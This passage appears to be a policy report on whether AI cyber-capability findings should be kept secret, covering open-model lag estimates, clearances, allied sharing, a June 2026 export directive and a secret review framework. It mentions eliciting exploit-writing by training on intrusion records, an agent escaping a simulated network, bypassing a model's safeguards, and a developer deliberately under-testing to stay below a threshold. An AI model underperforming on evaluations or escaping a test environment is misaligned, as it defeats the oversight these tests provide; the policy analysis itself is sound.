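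General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, which the British government's testers measured directly. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between open models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though the testers consider this weaker evidence because they had fewer networks than tasks. They also made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. Barry's more recent *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind, at the upper end of AISI's range.

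The gap also depends on which skill is measured. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open model, on 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web-page code. NIST reports that K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. But K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

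Rival companies with closed models can be much closer behind. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the company-network attack, and UK AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). Training a frontier model takes longer than 16 days, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, and keeping Mythos secret would hardly have delayed its release.

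These lags are an imperfect measure of independent development, because the rivals could read published scores and research and could often use the leading models. The Decoder reports that the President's science adviser accused Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, of "distilling" an Anthropic model, which means training its own model on that model's answers. If the accusation is true, Moonshot benefited from access to the model, and hiding Anthropic's test results would not have stopped the distillation.

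The estimates also count from a model's release, whereas A made its finding before release and then postponed the release. B cannot distil a model that A has not offered to anyone, so it might need longer than the published estimates. UK AISI warns that its results do not predict when open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months.

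### The security specialists' letter

Some specialists thought much of the capability had already spread. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce and the National Cyber Director to oppose the directive that had led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two days later the letter had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

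The letter, which was about access to models, called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. If several other models can do the same thing, classifying a test of one of them would protect little.

The signatories know the tools well, but they have a stake in the outcome. Stamos is chief product officer of Corridor, an AI security start-up that has an interest in keeping strong models on sale. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since its product looks more valuable if no other model comes close. Stamos's concessions are therefore more informative than the letter's slogan. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, he called Mythos "probably the best model for bug finding" and said it did really well at writing working exploits. He argued that the important change came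 in 2025, when several models became better than people at finding flaws.

The evidence supports the letter more strongly on finding flaws than on exploiting them. The security company Semgrep tested GLM-5.2 on one common kind of flaw, where an application fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, while the best Claude model scored 37% in Anthropic's coding tool. But Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits. Kimi K3's failure on all 41 flaws a few weeks later supports his claim.

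Epoch AI's June review of Mythos found a large jump in exploit-writing, about seven months ahead of the trend, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. The review could not tell how much better Mythos was at discovering flaws in practice, because spending on the search had risen too. There is some evidence that it was better, since the security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Overall, by June 2026, hiding that a model could find flaws would have delayed the spread of that capability very little, while hiding an unusually good way of turning flaws into exploits might have delayed its spread by some months.

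### What a one-year secrecy order would protect

Suppose the government forbids A to publish its elicitation method for a year. B would reach the same capability in one month with the published method, or in five months without help. The order therefore delays B by four months. During the last seven months of the order, B already has the capability, so A's secrecy no longer holds it back.

More generally, suppose B needs *L* months to reach the capability alone or *K* months with the published method, and the secrecy order lasts *S* months. Without the order, B reaches the capability after min(*L*, *K*) months. If there is an order and A publishes as soon as it expires, B reaches it after min(*L*, *S* + *K*) months.

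Extra time helps only if defenders can finish their work in it. In the table, they start on the first day, because the order lets A warn them privately, and they need either three months or nine. These are assumptions, not measurements. "Months exposed" is the number of months when B has the capability and the defenders are not ready.

| Months B needs alone | B arrives if A publishes | B arrives under the order | Months exposed if defenders need 3 (published / secret) | Months exposed if defenders need 9 (published / secret) |
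|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Month 1 | Month 2 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 7 |
| 5 | Month 1 | Month 5 | 2 / 0 | 8 / 4 |
| 7 | Month 1 | Month 7 | 2 / 0 | 8 / 2 |
| 18 | Month 1 | Month 13 | 2 / 0 | 8 / 0 |

The one-year limit affects B's arrival only in the last row. At the lags UK AISI measured, a seven-month order would have the same effect as a one-year order. Even a 90-day order would hold off a rival with a five-month lag until month four, only one month less than a one-year order would.

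Whether a secrecy order lets A warn defenders privately matters more than how long the order lasts, and an order that forbids the warning can easily be worse than none. Suppose A can't tell defenders anything until the order expires after 12 months, and they then need three months to prepare. They are ready in month 15, but B has had the capability since month five, so they are exposed for ten months unless an attack alerts them sooner. If A had published everything at the start, they would have been exposed for two months.

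Defenders may also waste the time they gain. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that finding flaws had never been the problem: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wrote in August of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. The companies have products to sell, but the lag figures partly support their warning.

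Stamos asks whether software contains a finite pool of flaws that defenders can use up or whether each better model will find new ones. If the pool is finite, four extra months of repairs are a lasting gain. If each model finds new flaws, the government would need to secure more time for repairs with every generation of models, and new generations arrive quickly. In February UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026)). At that rate the tasks become almost six times as long in a year, so by the time a one-year order expired, A's method would probably belong to an outdated model.

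### The graphite measurement

The best-known case of a withheld result holding back a rival comes from nuclear physics. In 1940, physicists in the United States, urged by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers on fission without a government order. One withheld paper showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. The American programme built its reactors around graphite. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it for key experiments.

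*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that German reactor scientists made their mistake about graphite themselves, and that American secrecy left it uncorrected. Quist writes only that their work "might have been significantly different" if they had learned of the American result. They would have had to see the paper, trust it over their own measurement and then obtain very pure graphite, since traces of boron absorb enough neutrons to spoil it. All of this could have happened, but it is a guess, because they never saw the paper.

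The case shows that secrecy has its best chance when a rival has wrongly ruled something out. Suppose B tests its own model with plain prompts, gets two successes in 50 and concludes that the model is no good at attacking networks. If A then publishes its own result of 19 successes in 50 and describes the three weeks of further work behind it, B learns that it stopped too early. If A keeps quiet, B may go on underestimating its model. Unlike the German mistake about graphite, however, B's mistake could itself spread the capability, because B may release the model believing it harmless, and a user may then discover what B missed.

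Secrecy also slowed the people it was supposed to help. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, failed to circulate an early draft of a British report on whether a bomb was feasible, and the physicist Gregory Breit was secretive about related research. Quist thinks the two men together probably delayed the American bomb significantly. The voluntary silence was also incomplete. One physicist withheld a paper on what became known as plutonium, but soon afterwards an American journal published another group's report containing a clue to the same idea, and the British embassy protested.

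### Whether hiding the bare fact matters

According to an old argument, the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and the United States revealed this by using it. If that is right, officials who announce that an AI system has a dangerous capability but classify the details have already revealed the most valuable information.

The history supports this only in part. After fission experiments were published in early 1939, many physicists recognised that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible, but they did not know whether anyone could make one at a bearable cost until the bombing of Hiroshima. A working example removes the fear of spending years on something that will fail, but a country that wants a bomb still needs uranium and a design.

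Hiding the bare fact was also difficult. According to Quist, a Russian expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing in 1940 and 1941 and concluded that the work was secret. Silence can reveal a finding in AI too. If A had promised customers a model in March and postponed it without explanation, its rivals would at least suspect a dangerous result.

News that something is possible helps people most when they had doubted it. A's rivals already expect each generation of models to be better at attacking networks, and they will keep buying chips whatever A announces. Criminals might learn more, because some of them may not have thought an automated attack worth trying. The encryption discoveries of December 2026 could be a stronger case for keeping even the existence of a finding secret. If experts had believed a widely used method was secure, they would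 learn where to look from a credible report of a weakness.

### Which parts are worth keeping secret

Secrecy is most likely to gain time when it covers the dangerous output itself. Withholding A's exploit delays others by however long they would need to find the flaw and write their own. A biological weapon design might stay out of reach much longer, but UK AISI's lag figures cannot be used to estimate how long because they cover only cyber abilities.

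The elicitation method is worth hiding only if others would be slow to think of it. Dennison said the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came from software that directed the model to the right parts of the code, more than from the choice of model. Many engineers would think of that method, but a rival might take longer to think of A's further training on records of past intrusions.

Withholding the test questions would not delay anyone for long, since others could write their own. Hiding the score would gain little time unless the score would correct a rival's mistake, and hiding the threshold would gain practically none. The mere fact that a model has the capability is worth hiding only when it would surprise people who could act on it.

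An experiment could replace some of this guesswork. In a secure laboratory, researchers could give several teams the same open-weight model and budget. Some teams would be told nothing, others would be told only that someone had reached 19 out of 50, and the rest would receive A's method. Comparing how long each group took to reach 19 would show how much time the bare fact and the method each save. Records of how quickly companies repair flaws after a private warning would help estimate how much defenders gain from a delay. If the teams that were told nothing needed only a few weeks, it would be hard to justify ordering A to keep its method secret for even 90 days.

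## Which rival developers and foreign governments could still be told

Secrecy gains time for defenders only if someone is allowed to warn them, and each form of secrecy permits different warnings. For example, the NSA could brief an allied government on its test of Developer A's model without telling the engineers who built the model.

The table lists seven possible recipients of the finding. Rival B makes closed models and employs a few people with security clearances. Rival C is a start-up with no cleared employees. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

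The first column of answers covers the NSA's result of 21 out of 50, because ordinary classification does not apply to A's own score of 19. The other columns cover A's own finding, on the assumption that an AI secrecy statute would copy the nuclear rules on access and that a secrecy order would let A apply for permits, as patent secrecy orders do.

| Recipient | Executive-order classification | Restricted-data statute | Secrecy order | Ordinary confidentiality |
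|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's uncleared engineers | No | No, even if they helped produce it | Yes, if they already knew; others need a permit | Yes |
| Rival B | Cleared staff who need it | Cleared staff who need it | With a permit | Yes, if A agrees |
| Start-up C | No | No | With a permit | Yes, if A agrees |
| Open-weight developer | Cleared staff, if it is American and has any | Cleared staff, if it is American and has any | With a permit | Yes, if A agrees |
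| UK AISI | Yes, if the US approves | Only under a special agreement | With a permit | Yes, if A agrees |
| EU AI Office | Yes, if the US approves | Only under a special agreement | With a permit | Yes, and A may have to report it |
| China | Only if the US deliberately releases it | Only after declassification | Almost certainly not | The score, probably; the exploit might need an export licence |

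Ordinary confidentiality allows the most sharing, but it lets A decide whether to share, and A has little commercial reason to give B a method that took three weeks to develop. Even so, in 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

### Clearances for people and companies

People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. An employer has to sponsor them for work that requires one, and the government then investigates their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. A Secret clearance usually takes months and a Top Secret one has often taken more than half a year, although an agency can grant a temporary clearance sooner.

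Only American citizens qualify for a security clearance. In rare cases the government gives a foreign expert access to particular material up to the Secret level, but never to restricted data. The Energy Department issues its own clearances, called Q and L, for restricted data.

The company needs a facility clearance as well. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that the company needs classified information for official work. Its most senior managers need personal clearances, and it must appoint a security officer. To keep classified documents on its premises, it also needs approved storage and computers.

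Officials then examine whether foreigners own, control or influence the company. The company has to disclose foreign directors, substantial foreign debts and any foreign shareholder with 5% or more of its stock. If a foreign investor could affect how the company is run, the government requires safeguards before it grants the clearance. A board resolution excluding the investor from classified matters may be enough for a small stake, but an investor with a controlling stake may have to hand the cleared business over to American citizens whom the government approves.

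These rules suit a maker of radar parts, with its long contracts and mostly American staff, better than an AI developer. An AI developer may have raised money from foreign funds, and it hires researchers from all over the world, so some of its best engineers could never get security clearances.

### A warning the recipient cannot pass on

Suppose the NSA decides that B should hear about the agency's test. It invites B's head of security, who has a Top Secret clearance, to a secure room, where she learns that a model like B's took over the simulated network in 21 of 50 attempts after testers trained it on records of past intrusions. She leaves without notes. B is about to release a model that its own testers judged harmless after trying only plain prompts.

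The engineers who could check the model have no clearances. She can't tell them to train it on intrusion records without disclosing the classified method, and if she just tells them to test harder, they may spend weeks on the wrong approach. She also can't put the method on B's training computers, which the government has not approved for classified work. If an engineer suggested intrusion records himself, she could not tell him he was right.

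She can still ask B's chief executive to delay the release. If he has no clearance, he must accept an expensive delay on her word, but he can agree without knowing the method. A secret briefing can therefore be enough to support a decision to wait. It is much less useful when the response requires technical work, such as fixing or retesting a model, because the people who do that work have not been briefed.

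The NSA could avoid the problem by testing B's model itself, if B lends it the model. It could also clear a small team at B in advance and give the team an approved computer, though testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. A simpler option is an unclassified instruction to all developers not to rely on plain prompts when they test for cyber abilities. That reveals very little, and it would have caught B's mistake. The agency could also share a tool built with secret knowledge, like the nuclear classifier that Anthropic developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration.

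The 2009 order also has an emergency provision. The head of an agency may authorise disclosure to people who would not otherwise be eligible, without declassifying the information, when there is an imminent threat to life or when defending the homeland requires it. An official could use this provision to warn hospitals during an attack, but it would be difficult to apply to a model that B plans to release next month.

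### Large firms and start-ups

B's few cleared employees give it an advantage over C. B may hear that a capability is dangerous, and perhaps roughly how testers brought it out, while C has to discover both for itself. B may also benefit commercially. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, points out that being named one of the government's trusted partners could be worth a good deal to a company.

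The NSA's result contains A's trade secrets, which limits what B can learn. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so the agency would need A's consent or some other legal basis before describing A's model in detail to a competitor. It could describe its own elicitation method more freely.

The government can sponsor clearances for small firms, and a company does not always need a defence contract to get them. Since 2010 the Department of Homeland Security has run a programme that clears selected people in private industry so that officials can share threat information with them. The NSA could sponsor C in a similar way, and a start-up with ten employees may need only two or three clearances.

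UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber abilities by four to seven months. If C starts the clearance process on the day of A's finding and waits eight months, it will probably be briefed after other developers have the capability. Sponsorship therefore has to begin before there is anything to disclose, which means officials must guess which start-ups will matter. C may not be able to help them. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the government's threshold.

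So sponsorship could deal with most of the unfairness between B and C if officials started early and paid the costs. It would do less for an open-weight developer, which may depend on volunteers in many countries whom the government cannot clear and the developer does not employ. Such a developer also has to get the warning before release, while safeguards can still help. If it is foreign, it would have to rely on its own government to pass on a warning. Ropes & Gray add that foreign developers may struggle to give a model to an American intelligence agency for testing, because their own governments could object.

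### Exchanging secrets with other governments

The United States can often share a classified finding more easily with an allied government than with an uncleared American company. Officials have to decide that sharing serves American interests and that the other government will protect the information. Many allies have signed agreements in which they promise to protect shared information and each side accepts the other's clearances.

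Britain has the closest arrangement with the United States. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have exchanged intelligence since the 1940s, so the NSA could quickly share its result of 21 out of 50 with GCHQ. But UK AISI is part of a civilian department, and GCHQ would normally need American permission to give it the result. With that permission, UK AISI could use the result to improve its own tests but not include it in its published reports.

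The European Union also has a 2007 agreement with the United States on protecting classified information, which covers the European Commission. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its cleared officials could lawfully receive an American finding. The agreement does not oblige the United States to share anything.

Restricted data is much harder to share. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the United States can share it with another country only under a special agreement, and the President must determine that the arrangement will not unreasonably endanger the United States. To receive important information about weapon design, a country must already have made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. These agreements go to Congress, which has a limited time to block them. Britain has had one since 1958.

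The progress requirement limits the number of countries with nuclear weapons, because a country without them cannot use the agreement to start building them. The same requirement would work badly for AI, since A's exploit would be as dangerous to a Portuguese hospital that uses the flawed software as to a British one, and Portugal should not need an advanced AI industry to qualify for a warning. An AI statute that copied the nuclear rules would need a separate, faster way to tell other governments about flaws in their networks.

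Patent secrecy is more flexible. NATO members agreed in 1960 to keep one another's defence inventions secret, so an inventor can seek a patent in an allied country while the invention stays secret in both. A new law for AI findings could let officials approve a disclosure to UK AISI on similar terms, but A would have to request each permit and wait for it.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the American government showed how hard it is to separate people by nationality at short notice, though the case was about access to models and no finding had been classified.

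Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a directive from the US government. It had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer (2026), an international law firm, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

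The government was concerned that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to help with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had written a report on the problem, and Sy and Hudgins say in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that Amazon's chief executive raised it with White House officials. The directive gave no details.

As written, the directive was aimed at foreigners and allowed Americans to keep using the models. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish their users' nationality. HSF Kramer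 reports that Anthropic soon changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect this information.

Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of approved American organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments.
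- On 1 July Fable 5 returned to users around the world.

HSF Kramer says the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic wrote that day that it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad, so foreign organisations could be left waiting for access after the formal controls had ended.

One customer, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, sued and said that losing the models had significantly harmed its business. RUSI concludes more broadly that US allies could lose a leading model overnight if the United States wished it. It expects this to strengthen calls in Europe and elsewhere for home-grown AI.

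The directive made no exception for UK AISI, although the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The wording was broad enough to cover British testers like any other foreign nationals. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, relaying a report by Politico, says that by September the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the United States wanted time to secure its own systems first.

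Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, and said that only a group of American organisations had access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. CBS News reported that OpenAI's chief executive had been talking that month about the importance of working with safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. UK AISI tested two OpenAI models in December, so it still had access to some American models.

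HSF Kramer calls the directive the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a general rule, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia. Export rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so they can restrict what a company shares with its own foreign employees.

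An export control divides people only by nationality, so if one applied to A's elicitation method, A could still give the method to uncleared American engineers at B and C. In principle, that would make an export control less restrictive for Americans than classification. In practice, A would have to know the nationality of everyone who could open the file. A could do this for a document shared with 40 employees, whereas Anthropic had about an hour and a half to do it for a public product with a vast number of users.

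Classifying the Amazon report would have been less disruptive in one respect, because it would not have switched off anyone's model. But it would have made the government's decision harder to dispute. Because the report was not secret, Anthropic could study it and run the same tests on other models. It reported publicly that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Sy and Hudgins' guest, a Wall Street Journal reporter, said that many security experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted.

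Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders did not have to take its word for it because some of them had also read the report. If the report had been classified, Anthropic's foreign engineers could not have read it, and its cleared staff could not have published a reply. A government can restrict a model without classifying the evidence, and leaving the report unclassified probably helped shorten the dispute in June.

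### Reporting to the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. RUSI notes that the office can also demand documents and run its own evaluations under a published law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

Several large American developers have also signed a voluntary EU code of practice. Under the code, a company sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks, including how it tested the model, by the time it puts the model on the European market.

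Suppose A has added safeguards and now wants to sell its model in Europe. Its report would have to cover the result of 19 out of 50 and explain how its testers obtained it. Ordinary classification does not prevent A from reporting this.

If the NSA has briefed a cleared manager at A on a better elicitation method that brought the score to 21, A cannot mention the method. Its report to the AI Office would be accurate about A's own test but leave out something A knows. Two extra successes hardly matter, but if the NSA had reached 45, the omission could seriously mislead European officials about the model.

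Under a restricted-data statute or a secrecy order, a developer would have to either break American law by answering the AI Office or risk a European fine by refusing. The simplest way to avoid both would be to keep the model off the European market, but then European customers would not get the model and European officials would not learn of the finding.

Congress could avoid most of this by writing an exception into the law. A secrecy order could then name the AI Office among the bodies that A may tell, if the office protected the information. Or the American government could itself send the finding to the AI Office under the 2007 agreement, and the office could accept that in place of the missing part of A's report. Either solution needs some trust between the two sides. RUSI reports that developers are already reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and American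 officials who want first access to new models may be even more cautious.

### The channel to China

China and the United States have no agreement for exchanging classified information, and American officials want to keep dangerous capabilities from China more than from any other country. But an AI agent that escapes from an American test could damage a Chinese network, and Chinese officials might mistake the accident for an attack.

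The United States and China announced a partial answer after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. A White House fact sheet, reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and a separate channel for incidents. The announcement gave no starting date and, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out, didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

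A channel for incidents would probably not carry A's finding, because A's model attacked a simulated network and harmed nobody. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected notifications about things that had already gone wrong, such as an agent breaking into a website or an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

If A's model got out of the simulation and into a Chinese company's network, the United States could say that an AI agent was responsible and that nobody had ordered the attack, without revealing the elicitation method or the score. There is a precedent in the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Neither had to explain how its weapons worked.

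The software flaw would be more awkward to disclose. Describing it would help China repair its network, but might also help Chinese hackers attack American companies that had not yet installed the repair. The United States could withhold the details until the software's maker was ready to publish a repair notice, which would reach China anyway.

The channel also depends on what each government knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how they protected sensitive information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) similarly argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds,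 endorsement by the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

On 10 November, before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to take their dialogue further by exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Developers could learn how to bring out a dangerous ability from general advice on testing, even if it included no classified result, so officials would have to separate advice such as "do not rely on plain prompts" from a working method like A's.

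The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the summit produced no major breakthrough. Bessent afterwards stressed a separate agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

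## Whether a secret finding can trigger a safety rule

Briefing rival B about Developer A's finding would not oblige B to do anything. A trigger could, by bringing a duty into force for every developer once one developer's model crosses a threshold. The attraction is that a cautious company does not fall behind, because its competitors have to be cautious at the same time. No American law appears to contain such a rule yet, so this one is hypothetical:

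*When any model takes control of the standard simulated company network in at least 10 of 50 attempts, every developer of a comparable model must, within 30 days, either stop offering it or add approved safeguards.*

For the rule to work, the people it affects need to know four things:

- the threshold, here 10 out of 50;
- that a model has crossed it;
- the evidence for that result;
- whether the other developers have complied.

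A's model succeeded 19 times, so the duty should now apply to everyone.

### Developer A's finding under the rule

Suppose only cleared officials know the threshold. B's latest model succeeds in eight attempts. If B knew the threshold was 10, it would see that the industry was close and could start building safeguards early. Instead, it learns of the duty only when an order arrives, and then has 30 days to do work that may take three months. B also can't argue that 10 is the wrong number or check that officials apply the same number to everyone.

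If officials publish the threshold but hide that A's model crossed it, they can still privately order each developer to add safeguards. B might well obey, but it would not know whether its competitors had received the same order, and the rule was supposed to remove that doubt. Outsiders could not tell whether no model had crossed the threshold, whether one had and every developer had quietly obeyed, or whether officials had ignored the result.

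Hiding the evidence causes a different problem, because B has to give up sales based on a competitor's test. If A has already built its safeguards, the rule costs A little and B a lot, so B will want to know whether the 19 successes are real. The test could also be wrong for innocent reasons, such as a setup error like UK AISI's in December. B's engineers might spot such an error quickly if they could see how the network was configured. They would also need logs of the runs and some account of the elicitation method, but not the exploit.

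Company A also has a reason to test badly. If its model crosses the threshold, the duty applies to A as well, so its testers might stop after trying plain prompts and report two successes in 50. Someone outside the company therefore has to see enough to notice if a test ended too early.

Finally, suppose everything is public except what developers did next. A withdraws its model. Five weeks later B releases a new one, and A cannot tell whether B added safeguards or ignored the rule. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI first confirmed that the risk had changed and announced the adjustment. If A had a similar policy, its response would depend on whether it believed B had added safeguards.

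Compliance is the easiest of the four to make public. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that B has added approved safeguards, although the design of a filter might help someone get round it. CNA reported that the six companies that signed the September accord promised to hire external auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could confirm that a signatory had added the safeguards, but the companies have not announced a common threshold that the auditors could use to determine when a duty had begun.

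### A secret threshold in practice

The designation of covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409 is the closest real case of a secret finding triggering a safety rule. The threshold is classified, and the NSA Director decides which models have crossed it. The case is only a partial match, because a designation applies to a single model and puts no duty on rival developers, and even the model's own developer takes part voluntarily.

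Outsiders know the definition of a covered model only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, people briefed at the White House said that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They said there was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". An open-weight model would fall outside this definition however good it was at attacking networks. For closed models, the threshold presumably rises as the leading model improves. If one company releases a stronger model, a competitor's model may no longer count as state-of-the-art, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

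The companies inside the process are only somewhat better off. They commented on a draft, but Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that they were essentially relying on their memory of the framework. The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that firms without a briefing might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. If so, officials test fewer models because of the secrecy.

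De Mooy objects that developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it. Besides her public list of capabilities, she wants officials to state what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA Director decides. She thinks classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter from more than two dozen organisations on the left and right asking the White House to release its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and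 Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The government can easily meet that demand safely, because a legal opinion does not help anyone attack a network.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries more about favouritism. Its hypothetical example is an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses the Democratic one. The example concerns access to models, but a safety rule triggered by a secret threshold would carry a similar risk. Officials could decide that a company they disliked had crossed the threshold and that a friendly one had not, and neither company could compare the two decisions. The think tank accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require disclosure whenever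 that happens, with access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments.

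Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) avoids the hardest question because it does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It asks for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the participants' names and the criteria for access. It quotes an unnamed White House official, who said in August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The nonprofit argues that undisclosed rules defeat the usual checks, since an excluded company cannot find out why it was excluded and courts cannot review an action they cannot identify.

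The science office responded in September with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of it redacted. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, learned little except that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had joined the discussions.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says it refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

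The government did have to supply an index describing each record, and the index is more informative than the 132 pages. It lists:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the scheme;
- 46 pages of messages, sent between 25 June and 17 September, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

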